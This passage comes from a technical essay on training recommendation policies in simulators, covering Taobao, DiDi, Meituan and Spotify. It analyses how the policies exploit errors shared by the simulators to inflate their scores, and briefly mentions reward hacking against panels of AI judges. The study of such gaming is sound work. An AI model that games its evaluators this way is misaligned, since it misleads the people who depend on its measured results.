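The vector (0.3, 0.4) has a norm of √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, which is 0.49 over the limit. A purchase is then worth 1 / 1.49, about 0.67, instead of 1. The policy gains from using this vector only if it brings at least 49% more purchases than the best vector within the limit. A vector with a norm of 0.06 has to bring 5% more.

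A vector's length is only a rough measure of its distance from the data, since a short vector can still point in a direction that the records barely cover. The constraint may also help by discouraging a policy from lengthening its vector just to increase simulated purchases. If the live engine ranked products as the public version does, doubling every weight would leave their order unchanged, and a real customer would see the same page. A simulated customer, however, responds to the vector itself and might buy more often when the weights are doubled. The constraint rules out no ranking, because a short vector can produce any order that a long one can.

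In a live comparison, a policy trained with the constraint consistently sold more goods, and a higher total value of goods, than one trained without it. This is good evidence of simulator exploitation. The unconstrained algorithm could have chosen any policy open to the constrained one, and it maximised simulated purchases directly, so it should have done at least as well in Virtual Taobao. If it did, its poorer sales on the real site mean that errors in the simulator inflated its score. But Shi and colleagues do not report the two simulated scores, so the constraint may instead have simply made training more stable.

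### Checks on the simulator

The team generated a million customers and compared them with Taobao's real ones on three features: the category of the search (eight groups), purchasing power (three levels) and whether they were high-level customers. The proportions were similar. This is a fairly easy test, because GAN-SD's objective already rewards a realistic mix of customer types. Matching each feature separately also doesn't guarantee realistic combinations, such as the right number of wealthy customers searching in a particular category.

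The main measure of behaviour was the purchase-page rate, the share of page views on which the customer buys something. This rate varied with the three customer features in Virtual Taobao much as it did on the real site. The team also divided one day's records into 12 periods, fitted a separate simulator to each, and ran the random policy in all of them. The simulated rates rose and fell with the real ones over the day.

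The 12-period test checked whether each simulator could reproduce the period it was fitted to, under the same random policy that had produced the records. A simulator can pass such a test and still give wrong results for a new policy. The faulty simulator in the earlier example of clips and documentaries would pass if the behaviour policy showed only clips.

Another experiment came closer to testing a new policy. The team built a simulator from one day's records and trained a constrained policy in it. It then built three more simulators from records collected a day, a week and a month later, and measured how much the policy improved on a random one in each. It repeated the procedure with behaviour cloning in place of MAIL. The resulting policy lost its advantage faster, and after a month it did worse than random.

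MAIL's policies therefore held up better as the data aged, but this was tested only in other simulators. Changes in customers may not be the only cause of the decline. Each simulator has its own fitting errors, so a policy that exploits errors in the first will lose some of its gain in the others even if customers behave the same way. A second simulator fitted to other records from the same day would have helped separate the two causes. This kind of test would not reveal errors common to every simulator, such as the absence of actual products.

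### The live results

In the live tests, Shi and colleagues compared the policy from Virtual Taobao with two supervised policies, which learned from the records without a simulator. The simpler one used only records that ended in a purchase and learned to predict the vector that the random policy had used. The other also learned to move its predictions away from vectors that had not led to a purchase, with a slight penalty on long vectors.

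The purchase-page rate was 0.096 for the simpler supervised policy, 0.098 for the more complex one and 0.101 for the policy trained in Virtual Taobao. The last rate is 5.2% higher than the first and 3.1% higher than the second. Because the published rates are rounded to three decimal places, the second gain could be anywhere from about 2.0% to 4.1%. The team could compare only two policies at a time, so these figures come from separate comparisons. Shi and colleagues also report a revenue gain of more than 2%.

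The paper describes the live performance as significantly better but gives no confidence intervals or test lengths. For a rate of 0.098 and a difference of 0.003, the rule from Larsen and colleagues, 16σ²/δ², gives a sample size of about 157,000 page views per group, if each page view is independent. Views by the same customer are not independent, so the true number is higher, but a site that collected 400 million records from one test group could reach it. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gain in purchase-page rate. Revenue is harder to measure because a few large orders can move the average.

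The purchase-page rate can also be higher for a search ranking that sells less, because it divides purchases by page views. Suppose that with one ranking, 10% of customers buy on the first page and 20% turn to a second, where 5% of them buy. With another ranking, 9.5% buy on the first page and 40% turn to the second, where again 5% buy. The second ranking sells more, with 11.5 purchases per 100 customers against 11. But it takes 140 page views instead of 120, so its purchase-page rate is 8.2% against 9.2%. This doesn't change the conclusion for Taobao, where the value and number of goods sold also rose.

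### Other explanations for the live gain

The live gain is evidence for the simulator, which came close to Jiang's "digital twin" for this one policy. But it provides little evidence about how accurate the simulated gains were, because Shi and colleagues measured simulated improvements against a random policy and live improvements against supervised ones. They don't give a simulated gain for the comparison they ran live, so the effect ratio, which is the simulated gain divided by the live gain for the same change, is unknown.

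The supervised policies were also easy to beat. Both learned by minimising squared error, so they tended to predict averages. If two groups of customers have the same recorded features, but one buys when the ranking puts cheap goods first and the other when it puts expensive goods first, the average weight on price is near zero. The policy then ignores price and may suit neither group. A stronger baseline would have used the random records to estimate how likely each vector was to lead to a purchase, then picked the most promising one, with no need for simulated sessions. If it had done as well as the policy from Virtual Taobao, there would have been little reason to build the full simulator. The published comparisons also leave out Taobao's regular search engine, whereas YouTube tested SlateQ against its highly optimised production ranker.

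Finally, the simulated customers have no history with the site. Each one arrives with a request and disappears after buying or leaving. Virtual Taobao wouldn't penalize a policy for selling people things they regretted, because they never have a next visit to skip. It also can't represent a shift in customers' preferences. Planning ahead can help only within one search, over the few pages a customer views. The live result therefore doesn't establish that a simulator can train a policy to keep customers coming back.

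### The public simulator as a benchmark

The team later released a version of Virtual Taobao, often called VirtualTB, for other researchers. They fitted it to a medium-sized, anonymised dataset, and its reward is the number of clicks on a page of ten products instead of a purchase. The team trained the live policy in a different simulator, so the live results don't directly validate VirtualTB.

Outsiders can't easily check it either. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2021) note in *RL4RS* that the VirtualTB release contains a small pre-trained simulator, with 11 customer features and 27 product features, but no raw records. Without the records, nobody else can rebuild the simulator or test its predictions against real behaviour. Wang and colleagues, who work at the Chinese games company NetEase, released their own records from an in-game shop, collected before and after the company deployed a reinforcement-learning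 policy there. Players bought an average of 4.89 items per session in the earlier set and 6.09 in the later one. The comparison was not randomised, but researchers can fit a model to behaviour under the old policy and test how well it predicts behaviour under the new one. The VirtualTB release doesn't contain the data for this test.

In the student project report *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2020) complain that VirtualTB doesn't specify its products and that a policy's choices don't affect what the customer does in the next round. Other descriptions seem to contradict the second complaint, since they give each customer three features that change during a session. The complaint and the descriptions could both be correct if those features change in the same way whatever the policy shows. Planning ahead would then gain nothing, and VirtualTB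 would be a poor test of algorithms designed to do it.

VirtualTB has nevertheless become a common benchmark for such algorithms, often under the label "online". Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Plug-and-Play Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Policy Synthesis for Deep Reinforcement Learning based Recommendation*, present results from the simulator under the heading "Online Experiment". *Generative Adversarial Reward Learning for Generalized Behavior Tendency Inference* (2021) describes it as an "online recommendation platform". The label is correct in the sense that "online" can have in reinforcement learning, where an algorithm interacts with its environment while it learns. But at a company that runs live tests, an online result usually means one with real users, as it does in Shi and colleagues' own paper. Readers who don't know that VirtualTB is a simulator could easily mistake these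 results for live ones.

The confusion matters because researchers draw practical conclusions from these scores. Chen, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Maximum In-Support Return Modeling for Dynamic Recommendation with Language Model Prior*, tested a recommender built on a language model in VirtualTB, which they call a "real-world online simulation platform". They conclude that their policy is robust and "adapts well during online interaction". The training data came from another algorithm running in the same simulator, so no real customer took part in training or evaluation. The seven existing methods in their comparison earned average rewards of 5.4 to 6.0 per page, each with a spread of roughly ±1.5 to 1.8. The differences between the averages are small compared with the spread, and the transformer-based methods had no clear advantage over older algorithms.

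An algorithm's lead on VirtualTB is hard to interpret even when it is larger than the noise. The simulator is fixed, so a more powerful algorithm may score higher because it serves the simulated customers better or because it exploits more of the simulator's errors. Shi and colleagues could tell the difference by testing their policies on Taobao, which researchers outside the company cannot do. *MTRec* (2025), by researchers from Huawei and several universities, reports its Virtual Taobao results as simulations and separately describes an A/B test on a short-video platform, in which average viewing time rose 7% over seven days.

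## How policies exploit a simulator's errors: driver incentives at DiDi

DiDi offers its drivers daily programs, each with a task and a bonus for completing it. Researchers from DiDi and Nanjing University treated the choice of program as a recommendation problem and trained policies on simulated drivers. In one experiment, a policy raised the simulated drivers' completed orders by 8.1% while cutting bonus costs by 10%. The researchers traced this result to a mistake that all their simulators shared.

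The policy picks one program per driver per day. Its state includes the driver's profile, recent orders and time online, along with the city and the weather. Its action sets the difficulty of the task and the size of the bonus, and a fixed rule finds the matching program. The reward is the number of orders the driver completes minus a weighted cost of the bonus. A driver, unlike Virtual Taobao's shoppers, comes back the next day, so one day's program can affect later days.

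### Errors that simulators share and errors that they don't

Training a policy in a simulator favors actions whose value the simulator overestimates, so the policy can learn to exploit the simulator's errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this can make even a slightly wrong model "dangerously wrong."

Suppose an engineer has 100 candidate policies that are all exactly as good as the current one. The simulator's estimate of each policy's gain has a random error with a standard deviation of 5%. The policy with the highest estimate will typically show a gain of about 12.5%, entirely because of simulator error.

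Training several simulators on the same records helps if their errors are unrelated. If each simulator's error has a standard deviation of 5%, averaging 15 of them reduces it to about 1.3%, and the best-looking policy then has an apparent gain of about 3%. But suppose the 15 share most of their error, with a standard deviation of 4% for the shared part and 3% for the part that differs. The standard deviation for each simulator is still 5%, since 4² + 3² = 5². After averaging, the best-looking policy now has an apparent gain of about 10%.

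Comparing the simulators with one another reveals only the errors they don't share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves a general version of this for panels of AI judges that score answers. Averaging the scores doesn't remove errors common to all the judges, and those errors don't make the judges disagree, so finding them takes evidence beyond the scores or further assumptions.

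Errors that differ between simulators come from things like the random starting point of training and the choice of training records. They tend to be large where records are scarce. Shared errors come from the records themselves, either because the records omit something that influenced both the recommendation and the response, or because the behaviour policy tried too few actions in each situation.

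### How a smaller bonus can appear to produce more work

Suppose half of a city's drivers are keen and would complete 10 orders a day without a bonus, while the other half are reluctant and would complete 4. Every 10 yuan of bonus adds one order a day for either kind. The managers know which drivers are which, so they offer keen ones 10 yuan and reluctant ones 30. In the records, drivers offered 10 yuan complete 11 orders a day, and drivers offered 30 yuan complete 7.

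If the records don't include keenness, a simulator fitted to them will find that

orders = 13 − 0.2 × bonus

This simulator fits the records perfectly but gets the effect of the bonus backwards. Drivers' keenness is a confounder, meaning that it affects both the bonus and the number of orders. A policy trained in this simulator will pay no bonuses. The simulator predicts that this will raise the average from 9 orders per driver to 13, a 44% increase, but the real average would fall to 7.

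More records of the same kind would give the same line. Fifteen simulators would also produce exactly that line, so checking for differences between them would not reveal a problem.

Recording keenness doesn't fully solve the problem either, because every keen driver got 10 yuan and every reluctant driver got 30. The records contain no evidence about what either kind would do with a different bonus. Giving a few drivers random bonuses would provide that evidence, as the random rankings did for Virtual Taobao.

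### DEMER: adding the missing influence

DEMER, a 2019 extension of MAIL, is meant to account for confounders without new experiments. It adds a hidden policy to MAIL's two imitated policies to represent influences missing from the records. In the example above, the hidden policy could come to represent keenness. It would raise some drivers' orders and lower others', leaving the bonus with its true positive effect.

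The records may not be enough to guarantee that outcome, because a simulator with hidden keenness and one with the backwards line reproduce the example equally well. The two can be told apart if the same driver gets different bonuses on different days while staying equally keen, so the method depends on the managers having varied their offers to the same driver.

DiDi tested a policy trained with DEMER in three cities and reported that completed orders rose by 11.74% and drivers' income by 8.71%. These gains are far larger than SlateQ's on YouTube, but neither figure subtracts the cost of the bonuses, and a policy that paid more could raise both. The results are good evidence that drivers respond to the bonus programs, but weaker evidence that the simulator helped identify which drivers to pay.

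Shang et al. (2021), in *Partially Observable Environment Estimation with Uplift Inference for Reinforcement Learning Based Recommendation*, extended the approach with a network that learns the causal effect of each action, the effect that is wrong in the backwards line. They report that the resulting policy performed well in live A/B tests at DiDi.

### Sim2Rec: fifteen guesses about drivers

Chen and colleagues thought it unrealistic to build an exact simulator of drivers. They used DEMER to train 15 simulators, with different random seeds and records from different cities, and treated each as a guess about how real drivers behave. Their method, Sim2Rec, trains one policy to do well in all 15 by inferring the type of driver.

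The idea comes from robotics. Engineers train a robot in many simulators with different amounts of friction, and it learns to infer from its own movements how slippery the floor is. Sim2Rec's policy similarly uses a recurrent network, which updates a short summary of the driver after each day's response. The policy bases its next choice on this summary and the driver's current state.

An invented example shows the benefit of adaptation. Suppose a daily bonus of 10 yuan brings in two more orders, worth 8 yuan each to the company, in half of the simulators and none in the other half. Paying the bonus earns 6 yuan a day in the first half and loses 10 in the second, so the best choice for a policy that can't distinguish the two is never to pay. A policy that pays on the first day and continues only if orders rise earns 42 yuan over a week in the first half and loses 10 in the second. Its average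 gain is 16 yuan per driver, compared with zero for never paying.

Trying things out on each driver takes time, and some of the information the policy needs is common to a whole city, such as the number of passengers. Sim2Rec therefore uses another network to compress the states and actions of all the drivers in a city into a short vector, which it combines with each driver's own history.

Chen and colleagues first tested Sim2Rec in a RecSim environment where clickbait raises engagement now but lowers satisfaction later. One hidden setting was 14 in the target environment and ranged from 6 to 21 in the training simulators. The hardest version of the test excluded simulators with values within 3 of the target. Sim2Rec's policy still performed nearly as well as one trained in the target environment, while a policy trained without allowing for the gap did much worse. This is encouraging for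 cases where the target lies within the simulators' range, but the test did not cover cases where every simulator is wrong in the same direction.

### The safeguards

Sim2Rec also has several rules that keep the policy away from situations where the simulators are unreliable. The first is a penalty for disagreement:

U(s, a) = average over simulators j of ‖μⱼ(s, a) − μ̄(s, a)‖

Here μⱼ(s, a) is simulator j's prediction for action a in state s, and μ̄(s, a) is the average prediction. Training subtracts 0.01 × U from the reward. *MOPO* (2020), a method for learning from fixed records, used a similar penalty earlier. The penalty lets a policy depart from the behaviour policy when the predicted gain justifies the risk, whereas a strict limit would forbid it.

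Each simulation also starts from a real driver's recorded situation and lasts at most five days, because each day's prediction becomes part of the next day's input and errors accumulate. An error that inflated a driver's predicted activity by 3% a day would compound to about 16% after five days and 143% after 30.

These two rules mainly address errors that differ between simulators or build up over time. Two filters address errors that the simulators share. The first removes drivers whose simulated orders don't rise with the bonus in any simulator. The second requires actions to stay within the range the driver received over the previous 14 days. If the policy leaves that range, the simulation ends with a reward equal to the worst possible daily reward divided by 1 − γ, which is ten times that reward at Sim2Rec's discount factor of γ = 0.9.

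### What happened without them

To measure the safeguards' effect, Chen and colleagues trained policies in 12 of the simulators and tested them in held-out simulators. The table gives changes relative to the behaviour policy.

| Training method | Orders, in training | Orders, held-out simulator | Cost, in training | Cost, held-out simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Sim2Rec | +1.6% | +2.0% | +4.5% | +0.9% |
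| No disagreement penalty or short simulations | +2.3% | +1.3% | −4.0% | −8.0% |
| No filters | +8.2% | +8.1% | −11.1% | −10.0% |

Without the penalty or short simulations, the gain in orders fell from 2.3% to 1.3% in the held-out simulator. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 43% deterioration and conclude that the policy had exploited errors particular to the training simulators. That is plausible, but the drop is only one percentage point. The policy also cut costs by 8% in the held-out simulator, so on these figures it looks at least as attractive as the full method. The experiment removed both rules together, so it can't show which one mattered.

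Comparing Sim2Rec with a policy trained in the standard way, with no allowance for the reality gap, gives stronger evidence that errors differ between simulators. The standard policy's average return was 0.450 in one held-out simulator, 0.241 in another and 0.027 in the third. Sim2Rec's return was between 0.470 and 0.483 in all three. Testing only in the first simulator would have revealed little wrong with the standard policy.

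By contrast, the policy trained without filters increased orders by almost as much in the held-out simulator (8.1%) as in training (8.2%). Testing on a held-out simulator is the usual way to detect overfitting, but this policy passed because the held-out simulator was built from the same kind of records as the others and had the same error.

Chen and colleagues found the mistake with an intervention test. They raised or lowered the bonus in each driver's records, kept everything else the same, and recorded how many orders the simulators predicted. They then sorted the drivers' response curves into five clusters, which looked similar across simulators. In some clusters, predicted orders fell as the bonus rose, which contradicts common sense. About 15% of drivers were in the same implausible cluster in every simulator. A policy could cut those drivers' bonuses and be rewarded with more simulated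 orders.

*Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a research agenda for AI agents that make recommendations, argues that researchers should evaluate simulators with "targeted behavioral probes" of this sort. The intervention test is easy to run and needs no new data, but it can only find errors that contradict what researchers already know. For example, it would have missed a threefold exaggeration of a positive effect of bonuses, because every curve would still have sloped in the expected direction.

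The prior knowledge could also be wrong. Some drivers may go home once they have earned a certain amount, in which case a larger bonus really would reduce their orders. This seems unlikely to explain the result, because managers had good reason to offer larger bonuses to drivers who were working less, which would create the same pattern. But nobody tested the unfiltered policy on real drivers, so the conclusion that its gain was spurious is based on reasoning about incentives. The filter also means that the policy gets no training on the drivers it removes, although it has to choose programs for them once DiDi deploys it.

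### The seven-day test

Chen and colleagues then split real drivers into two groups, both of which had been getting programs from the same human-designed policy. For seven days, one group got programs from Sim2Rec and the other from DR-UNI, a policy trained with the same simulators and learning algorithm but without the networks that infer each driver's type. Average daily reward rose by 6.9% under Sim2Rec and by 0.1% under DR-UNI.

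Training a single fixed policy on 15 simulators apparently did no harm to real drivers' results, but it didn't improve on the human policy either, with a difference of only 0.1%. This would be expected if the policy had to compromise because different actions worked best in different simulators, as in the example of the 10-yuan bonus. The gap between this result and the adaptive policy's 6.9% gain is good evidence that adapting to each driver produced most of that gain.

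The live result isn't evidence for the penalty or the filters, because the test didn't compare Sim2Rec with a version that lacked them. It also can't be used to calculate an effect ratio, because the table gives simulated results for orders and costs separately, while the live result is for a reward that combines them.

The measured gain could also be too large if the drivers in one group affected those in the other. Chen and colleagues assume they didn't, since drivers know little about one another's programs, but drivers can compete for passengers without that knowledge. Suppose passengers in a city take a fixed number of rides, and a new policy encourages one group to work longer. If that group completes 5% more orders and the other 5% fewer, the test will show a gap of 10 percentage points although the city's total hasn't changed.

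The results contain some evidence against this. If Sim2Rec's drivers had taken many rides from the others, the other group's reward should have fallen, but it rose by 0.1%. DR-UNI could have produced a real gain that hid the loss, but the gain and the loss would have to be about the same size.

DiDi's more recent tests divide traffic in other ways. *D³-Subsidy* (2026) describes a seven-day test, in one city, of a method for paying driver subsidies. The test randomly assigned half of the orders to each policy. *ALIGN-HOLD* (2026) reports a 28-day test in five Brazilian cities that assigned requests to the old or new policy in 30-minute time slices, so drivers in the same place would not be competing under different policies during a slice. Neither approach suits a bonus program that lasts a whole day. To test one, the company would have to alternate whole days or compare whole cities.

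### GALILEO: courier allowances in six cities

*Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2022) addresses the same problem on a food-delivery platform. Several of the researchers worked at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, and two had also worked on Sim2Rec. They tried to train a simulator that predicts the effect of an action correctly, instead of filtering out its errors afterwards.

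They illustrate the problem with a ball that a controller tries to keep near a line at a height of 62.5. When the ball is at height y, the controller pushes it with force a = (62.5 − y) / 15, and the ball moves to y + a, plus some noise. Rearranging the controller's rule gives y = 62.5 − 15a, so the ball's next height also equals 62.5 − 14a, plus the same noise. Both formulas fit the records. According to the first, increasing a by 1 raises the ball by 1, but according to the second, it lowers the ball by 14.

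These records are complete, since they include both the height and the push. The trouble is that the controller nearly always makes the same push at the same height. Chen and colleagues varied how often the controller departed from its rule and by how much. When every push included a random amount of up to 1 in either direction, ordinary supervised learning predicted the effects of untried pushes about as well as their own method, GALILEO, with an error of 5.15 against GALILEO's 5.17. When only one push in 20 had a random component, of at most 0.05, the error was 37.5 for supervised learning and 6.2 for GALILEO.

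Ordinary training minimises the average error on the records, so a handful of unusual actions have little influence. GALILEO is instead trained to minimise the simulator's error under the policy where that error is largest. Data from that policy can't be collected, so GALILEO approximates it by reweighting the existing records. Two discriminators help to set the weights. One scores how real a combination of situation, action and outcome looks, and the other scores only the situation and action. The difference between their scores indicates whether the predicted outcome is implausible given the action. Records where the predictions look unrealistic get more weight, however rare they are.

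On the delivery platform, managers had a fixed daily budget for allowances, which are extra payments to couriers. They set the amount for each period of the day and offered more when couriers were scarce. A supervised model fitted to these records therefore predicted, in almost all of the six cities, that higher allowances would reduce the number of orders couriers took. Under such a model, the best policy is to cancel the allowances. GALILEO predicted in all six cities that couriers would take more orders when allowances were higher.

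Besides checking the direction of the curves, the team ran a randomised trial of allowances in one city. They sorted the results by each model's predicted effect and checked whether the real effects were larger at the top of the list. GALILEO's ordering was better than random, while the supervised model's was not. Unlike Sim2Rec's intervention test, this test compares the predictions with what real people did when allowances were assigned at random, so it could have exposed errors that nobody suspected.

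The live tests compared the managers' policy with an allocation that a planning algorithm had found using GALILEO's simulator. The team randomly split each city into two parts and measured the share of orders that couriers accepted within five minutes, for 10 days before the change and 14 days after it. They then subtracted the control part's change from the treated part's. The gains in the six cities were 1.63, 0.79, 0.41, 0.27, 0.20 and 0.14 percentage points, an average of about 0.57.

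Chen and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these gains, and the smallest could easily be noise. But if the policy had made no difference, all six cities would have shown a gain only about one time in 64. The fixed budget also makes the result easier to interpret than DEMER's, because the new policy was meant to improve service by moving allowances between times of day instead of paying more in total.

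The comparison shows that GALILEO's simulator was good enough to train a policy that improved on the managers' judgement, but not how much of the improvement came from GALILEO's way of training. No group got a policy from a simulator corrected by simpler means, such as dropping the implausible couriers or weighting unusual allowances more heavily.

Policies trained in GALILEO's models still need safeguards. In simulated robot-control tasks, Chen and colleagues trained policies in these models without a disagreement penalty. When the simulations ran for 1,000 steps, errors accumulated so much that none of the models, including GALILEO's, produced a reasonable policy. They got useful results in some tasks only by limiting the simulations to 10 to 40 steps.

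### Correcting the ratings before simulating

Similar errors affect simulators built from ratings. Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues point out in *Keeping Dataset Biases out of the Simulation* (2020) that people mostly rate things they like. In a Yahoo music dataset, 24.6% of the ratings users chose to give were the maximum of 5, compared with 2.6% when users rated songs picked at random. A simulator fitted to ratings users chose to give will produce simulated users who like far more songs than real users do.

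The size of the error depends on how much more likely people are to rate what they enjoy. Suppose 20 of 100 people are fans of a song and would give it 5, while the other 80 would give it 2, so the true average is 2.6. If half of the fans rate it but only a tenth of the others do, the recorded ratings are ten 5s and eight 2s, which average 3.7. Counting each fan's rating twice and every other rating ten times recovers 2.6. Popular items cause a similar problem because they get more ratings, but the direction of the error depends on whether people like them more than the average item.

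Huang and colleagues' simulator, SOFA, corrects the estimated ratings before using them to generate clicks. They also introduced a better test, judging SOFA by the performance of policies trained in it, whereas earlier researchers had judged simulators by how accurately they predicted clicks or viewing time. The biases in the records led to worse policies, and the correction reduced this effect. The researchers could check this because their two datasets include ratings of randomly chosen items. They did not test the policies on live users.

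Wu, Xie and colleagues, in *Sim-to-Real Interactive Recommendation via Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, correct the reward instead of the simulator. Their method, S2R-Rec, compares simulated responses with a small sample of real ones and adds

Δr = log p_real − log p_sim

to the reward, where p_real and p_sim are the probabilities of the user's next state in reality and in the simulator. If a response has a 40% chance in the simulator but only 10% in reality, Δr is about −1.4, so a policy gains less by relying on it. This can in principle catch an error common to every simulator, because the real sample is outside evidence. But the sample has to cover the responses that the new policy brings about, which is hard to arrange before deploying it. In the published experiments, both the "simulated" and the "real" users came from film and anime ratings, with different genres standing in for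 the two environments.

### Which safeguards real users have tested

A live test of a complete system is weaker evidence for any one safeguard than a live test comparing the system with and without that safeguard. The methods differ considerably in which kind of evidence they have.

| Safeguard | Error it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Action norm constraint (Taobao) | Actions far from the records | Live comparison with and without it |
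| Adapting to each driver (Sim2Rec) | Differences between simulators | Live comparison with and without it |
| Hidden policy (DEMER) | Missing confounders | Live gains for the complete policy |
| Reweighted training (GALILEO) | Too little variety in past actions | Randomised trial of the predictions, and live gains for the complete policy |
| Disagreement penalty and short simulations (Sim2Rec) | Errors that differ between simulators or accumulate | Simulated comparison |
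| Response and range filters (Sim2Rec) | Errors common to all simulators | Simulated comparison and intervention test |
| Corrected ratings (SOFA), corrected rewards (S2R-Rec) | Biased records, mismatched responses | Public datasets |

The most important gap is in the evidence for the filters. The filters address errors that disagreement between simulators can't reveal, and that evidence comes from a policy that was never tested on real drivers.

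DiDi has since shown that it can test the parts of a policy on live traffic. *EXHOLD* (2026) describes a policy that decides how long to hold ride requests before matching them with drivers. The full version raised completed trips by 0.49%. When the team removed all its adjustments to the reward, completed trips fell by 1.76% and drivers' income by 1.85%. Those tests concerned the design of the reward, not errors in a simulator, but they suggest how such a comparison can harm real passengers and drivers, who had to use the worse versions.

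The same test of Sim2Rec's filters could cost more, because the unfiltered policy's apparent success came from cutting bonuses. Randomly varying the bonuses of a small group of drivers would be cheaper, and would show directly whether the 15% of drivers with implausible responses really work less when DiDi offers them larger bonuses.

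## Whether a simulated gain predicts a live one: Spotify and YouTube Music

At Taobao and DiDi, researchers published simulated gains for one comparison and live gains for another, so the results don't show how accurate the simulated gains were. Spotify and YouTube Music came closer to a direct check by each testing several policies on both simulated and real users. The published numbers only partly support both teams' conclusion that their simulators predicted live results well.

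### Four senses of holding up

A simulated gain can hold up in four senses:

1. The live gain has the same sign as the simulated one.
2. The live test ranks the policies in the same order as the simulator.
3. The live gain is about the same size. The effect ratio (simulated gain divided by live gain) measures this, and 1 is a perfect match.
4. The live gain lies inside the interval that the simulator gave for its estimate.

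Suppose a simulator shows a gain of 6% for policy A, with an interval of 5% to 7%, and a gain of 3% for policy B, with an interval of 2% to 4%. In live tests, A gains 2% and B gains 1%. The signs and the ranking are right, but each simulated gain is three times the live one (an effect ratio of 3), and both live gains are outside the intervals. An engineer could use this simulator to choose between A and B, but a manager could not rely on it to decide whether A's gain is worth the cost of extra servers.

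Each sense of prediction can also hold for bad reasons. An interval from −20% to +20% will contain almost any live result. A simulator can rank two policies correctly even if it shows gains for both and real users dislike both. The effect ratio becomes meaningless when the live gain is close to zero. If a test measures a gain of 0.1%, give or take 1%, the true ratio could be almost any number, positive or negative. Live tests also have errors, so a mismatch doesn't always mean the simulator is wrong.

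### Spotify's playlist agent

When a Spotify listener picks a type of music, such as indie pop, the system chooses and orders tracks from a pool for that type. Tomasi, Cauteruccio and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Music Playlist Generation via Simulation-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy, which they call an agent, to do this. There are about 10⁸⁹ ways to pick and order 30 tracks from a pool of 1,000. SlateQ handles a similarly large number of combinations by assuming that the user picks at most one item from a page, but people listen to many tracks on a playlist. The Spotify agent therefore builds the playlist one track at a time, and a simulated listener responds to each track.

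The team trained two models of the listener on sessions in which Spotify had shuffled the tracks at random. Both models predict whether the listener will complete a track, skip it, or play it for longer than a set number of seconds. The order-blind model uses only the track, the listener and the context, such as the time of day. The sequential model also uses the earlier tracks and the listener's responses to them, which it processes with an LSTM, a type of neural network with a memory. It is more accurate because a listener's responses within a session tend to be similar. For example, someone who has just skipped three songs is likely to skip the next.

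Tomasi and colleagues nevertheless trained the agent on the model that ignores track order, because it was faster and training on the sequential model was far more difficult. The agent's network estimates a long-term value for each track still in the pool, and the agent adds the track with the highest value to the playlist. The reward for each track is the probability that the simulated listener completes it. The network takes a description of each track as input, so one agent can serve every pool, including pools with tracks it hasn't seen before.

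### Why an order-blind listener leaves nothing to plan for

Suppose a playlist has room for two of three tracks, which the listener would complete with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. In an order-blind model, these probabilities don't depend on which tracks came before. The best playlist therefore has the first two tracks, for 1.5 expected completions. A greedy ranking, which sorts the tracks by probability, finds this playlist without reinforcement learning.

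Suppose the first track is jarring and lowers the chance of completing the next one by 0.5. The greedy ranking still puts it first and gets 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 expected completions. Playing it last gets 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5. A policy that looks ahead could find the better order, but only if it trains on a simulated listener whose responses depend on track order.

This argument assumes that sessions have a fixed length. *Simulated Spotify Listening Experiences for Reinforcement Learning with TensorFlow and TF-Agents* (Kanoria, Cauteruccio and colleagues, 2023), a post about the project, describes a possible rule that ends a simulated session after several skips in a row. Track order could then matter even if the response to each track didn't depend on it, because a run of poor tracks would cut the session short. However, the team used fixed-length sessions in its published simulations.

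Tomasi and colleagues acknowledge that greedy ranking is optimal in the order-blind model. They had therefore trained their agent to approximate a rule they could have used directly. They compared the agent with greedy ranking in an experiment on public Spotify data, in which each policy ordered 15 tracks and the sequential model scored the results. The average number of completions was 0.98 for a random order, 1.94 for the agent and 2.46 for the greedy ranking. The agent achieved only about two thirds of the greedy ranking's improvement over random order, and in some sessions the simulated listener skipped every track the agent chose.

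A live test of this agent could therefore show whether a policy trained on simulated listeners is good enough for real ones, but not whether planning a playlist ahead is useful.

### The one-week test

The team randomly divided users into five groups for a week. One group got Spotify's usual playlists. Each of the other four got playlists from a different policy: the agent, the greedy ranking, a random order, or "cosine similarity", which ranked tracks by how closely their numerical profiles matched the listener's. The data covered 2 million users and 4 million sessions.

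The agent raised the number of completed tracks per session by 10.17% compared with the usual playlists (95% interval −26.79% to 47.13%). The share of started tracks that listeners completed was 5.39% higher (−14.8% to 25.58%), and the skip rate was 7.8% lower (−23.52% to 7.92%). The greedy ranking lowered completions per session by 2.9% (−39.38% to 33.59%). None of these differences is statistically significant.

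Tomasi and colleagues regard this as a success because they expected the agent to match the production system. But finding no significant difference is easy when the intervals are so wide. The interval for completions is compatible with losing a quarter of them or gaining almost half. The differences that matter are usually small, as a newer Spotify test illustrates. In *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation*, Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026) report that a new playlist ranker raised track streams by 0.75%, with an interval of 0.54% to 0.96%. They say gains of this size are similar to those from the last complete rebuild of the ranker. The interval for the agent's completions is about 176 times as wide.

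The interval is also surprisingly wide for a test with 2 million users. Five equal groups would have 400,000 users each. If the standard deviation of completions were as large as the average, the interval would extend only about 0.4% either way, compared with the published 37%. Variation between individual users would explain the published interval only if the standard deviation were about 84 times the average, which is implausible. Spotify may have calculated the intervals from a much smaller number of units, such as averages for groups of users. Whatever the reason, the test was too imprecise to establish that the agent was as good as the system it would replace.

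In the newer test, Felekis and colleagues' ranker was no better than the old one at predicting responses in logged data, but it did better with real listeners. The logs contain tracks that earlier policies had selected, whereas a live ranker has to score a much broader set. A user model fitted to logs has the same difficulty, although this comparison didn't involve simulated users.

### A strong correlation from four policies

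The main claim about Spotify's simulator is that its scores were "strongly correlated" with live results. To test this, Tomasi and colleagues scored the four experimental policies with the sequential model. They sensibly had not used this model to train the agent, since scoring a policy with its own training model rewards it for exploiting that model's mistakes. They plotted the simulated scores against the live ones. Random order came last in both the simulation and the live test, cosine similarity came next, and the agent and the greedy ranking were nearly tied at the top.

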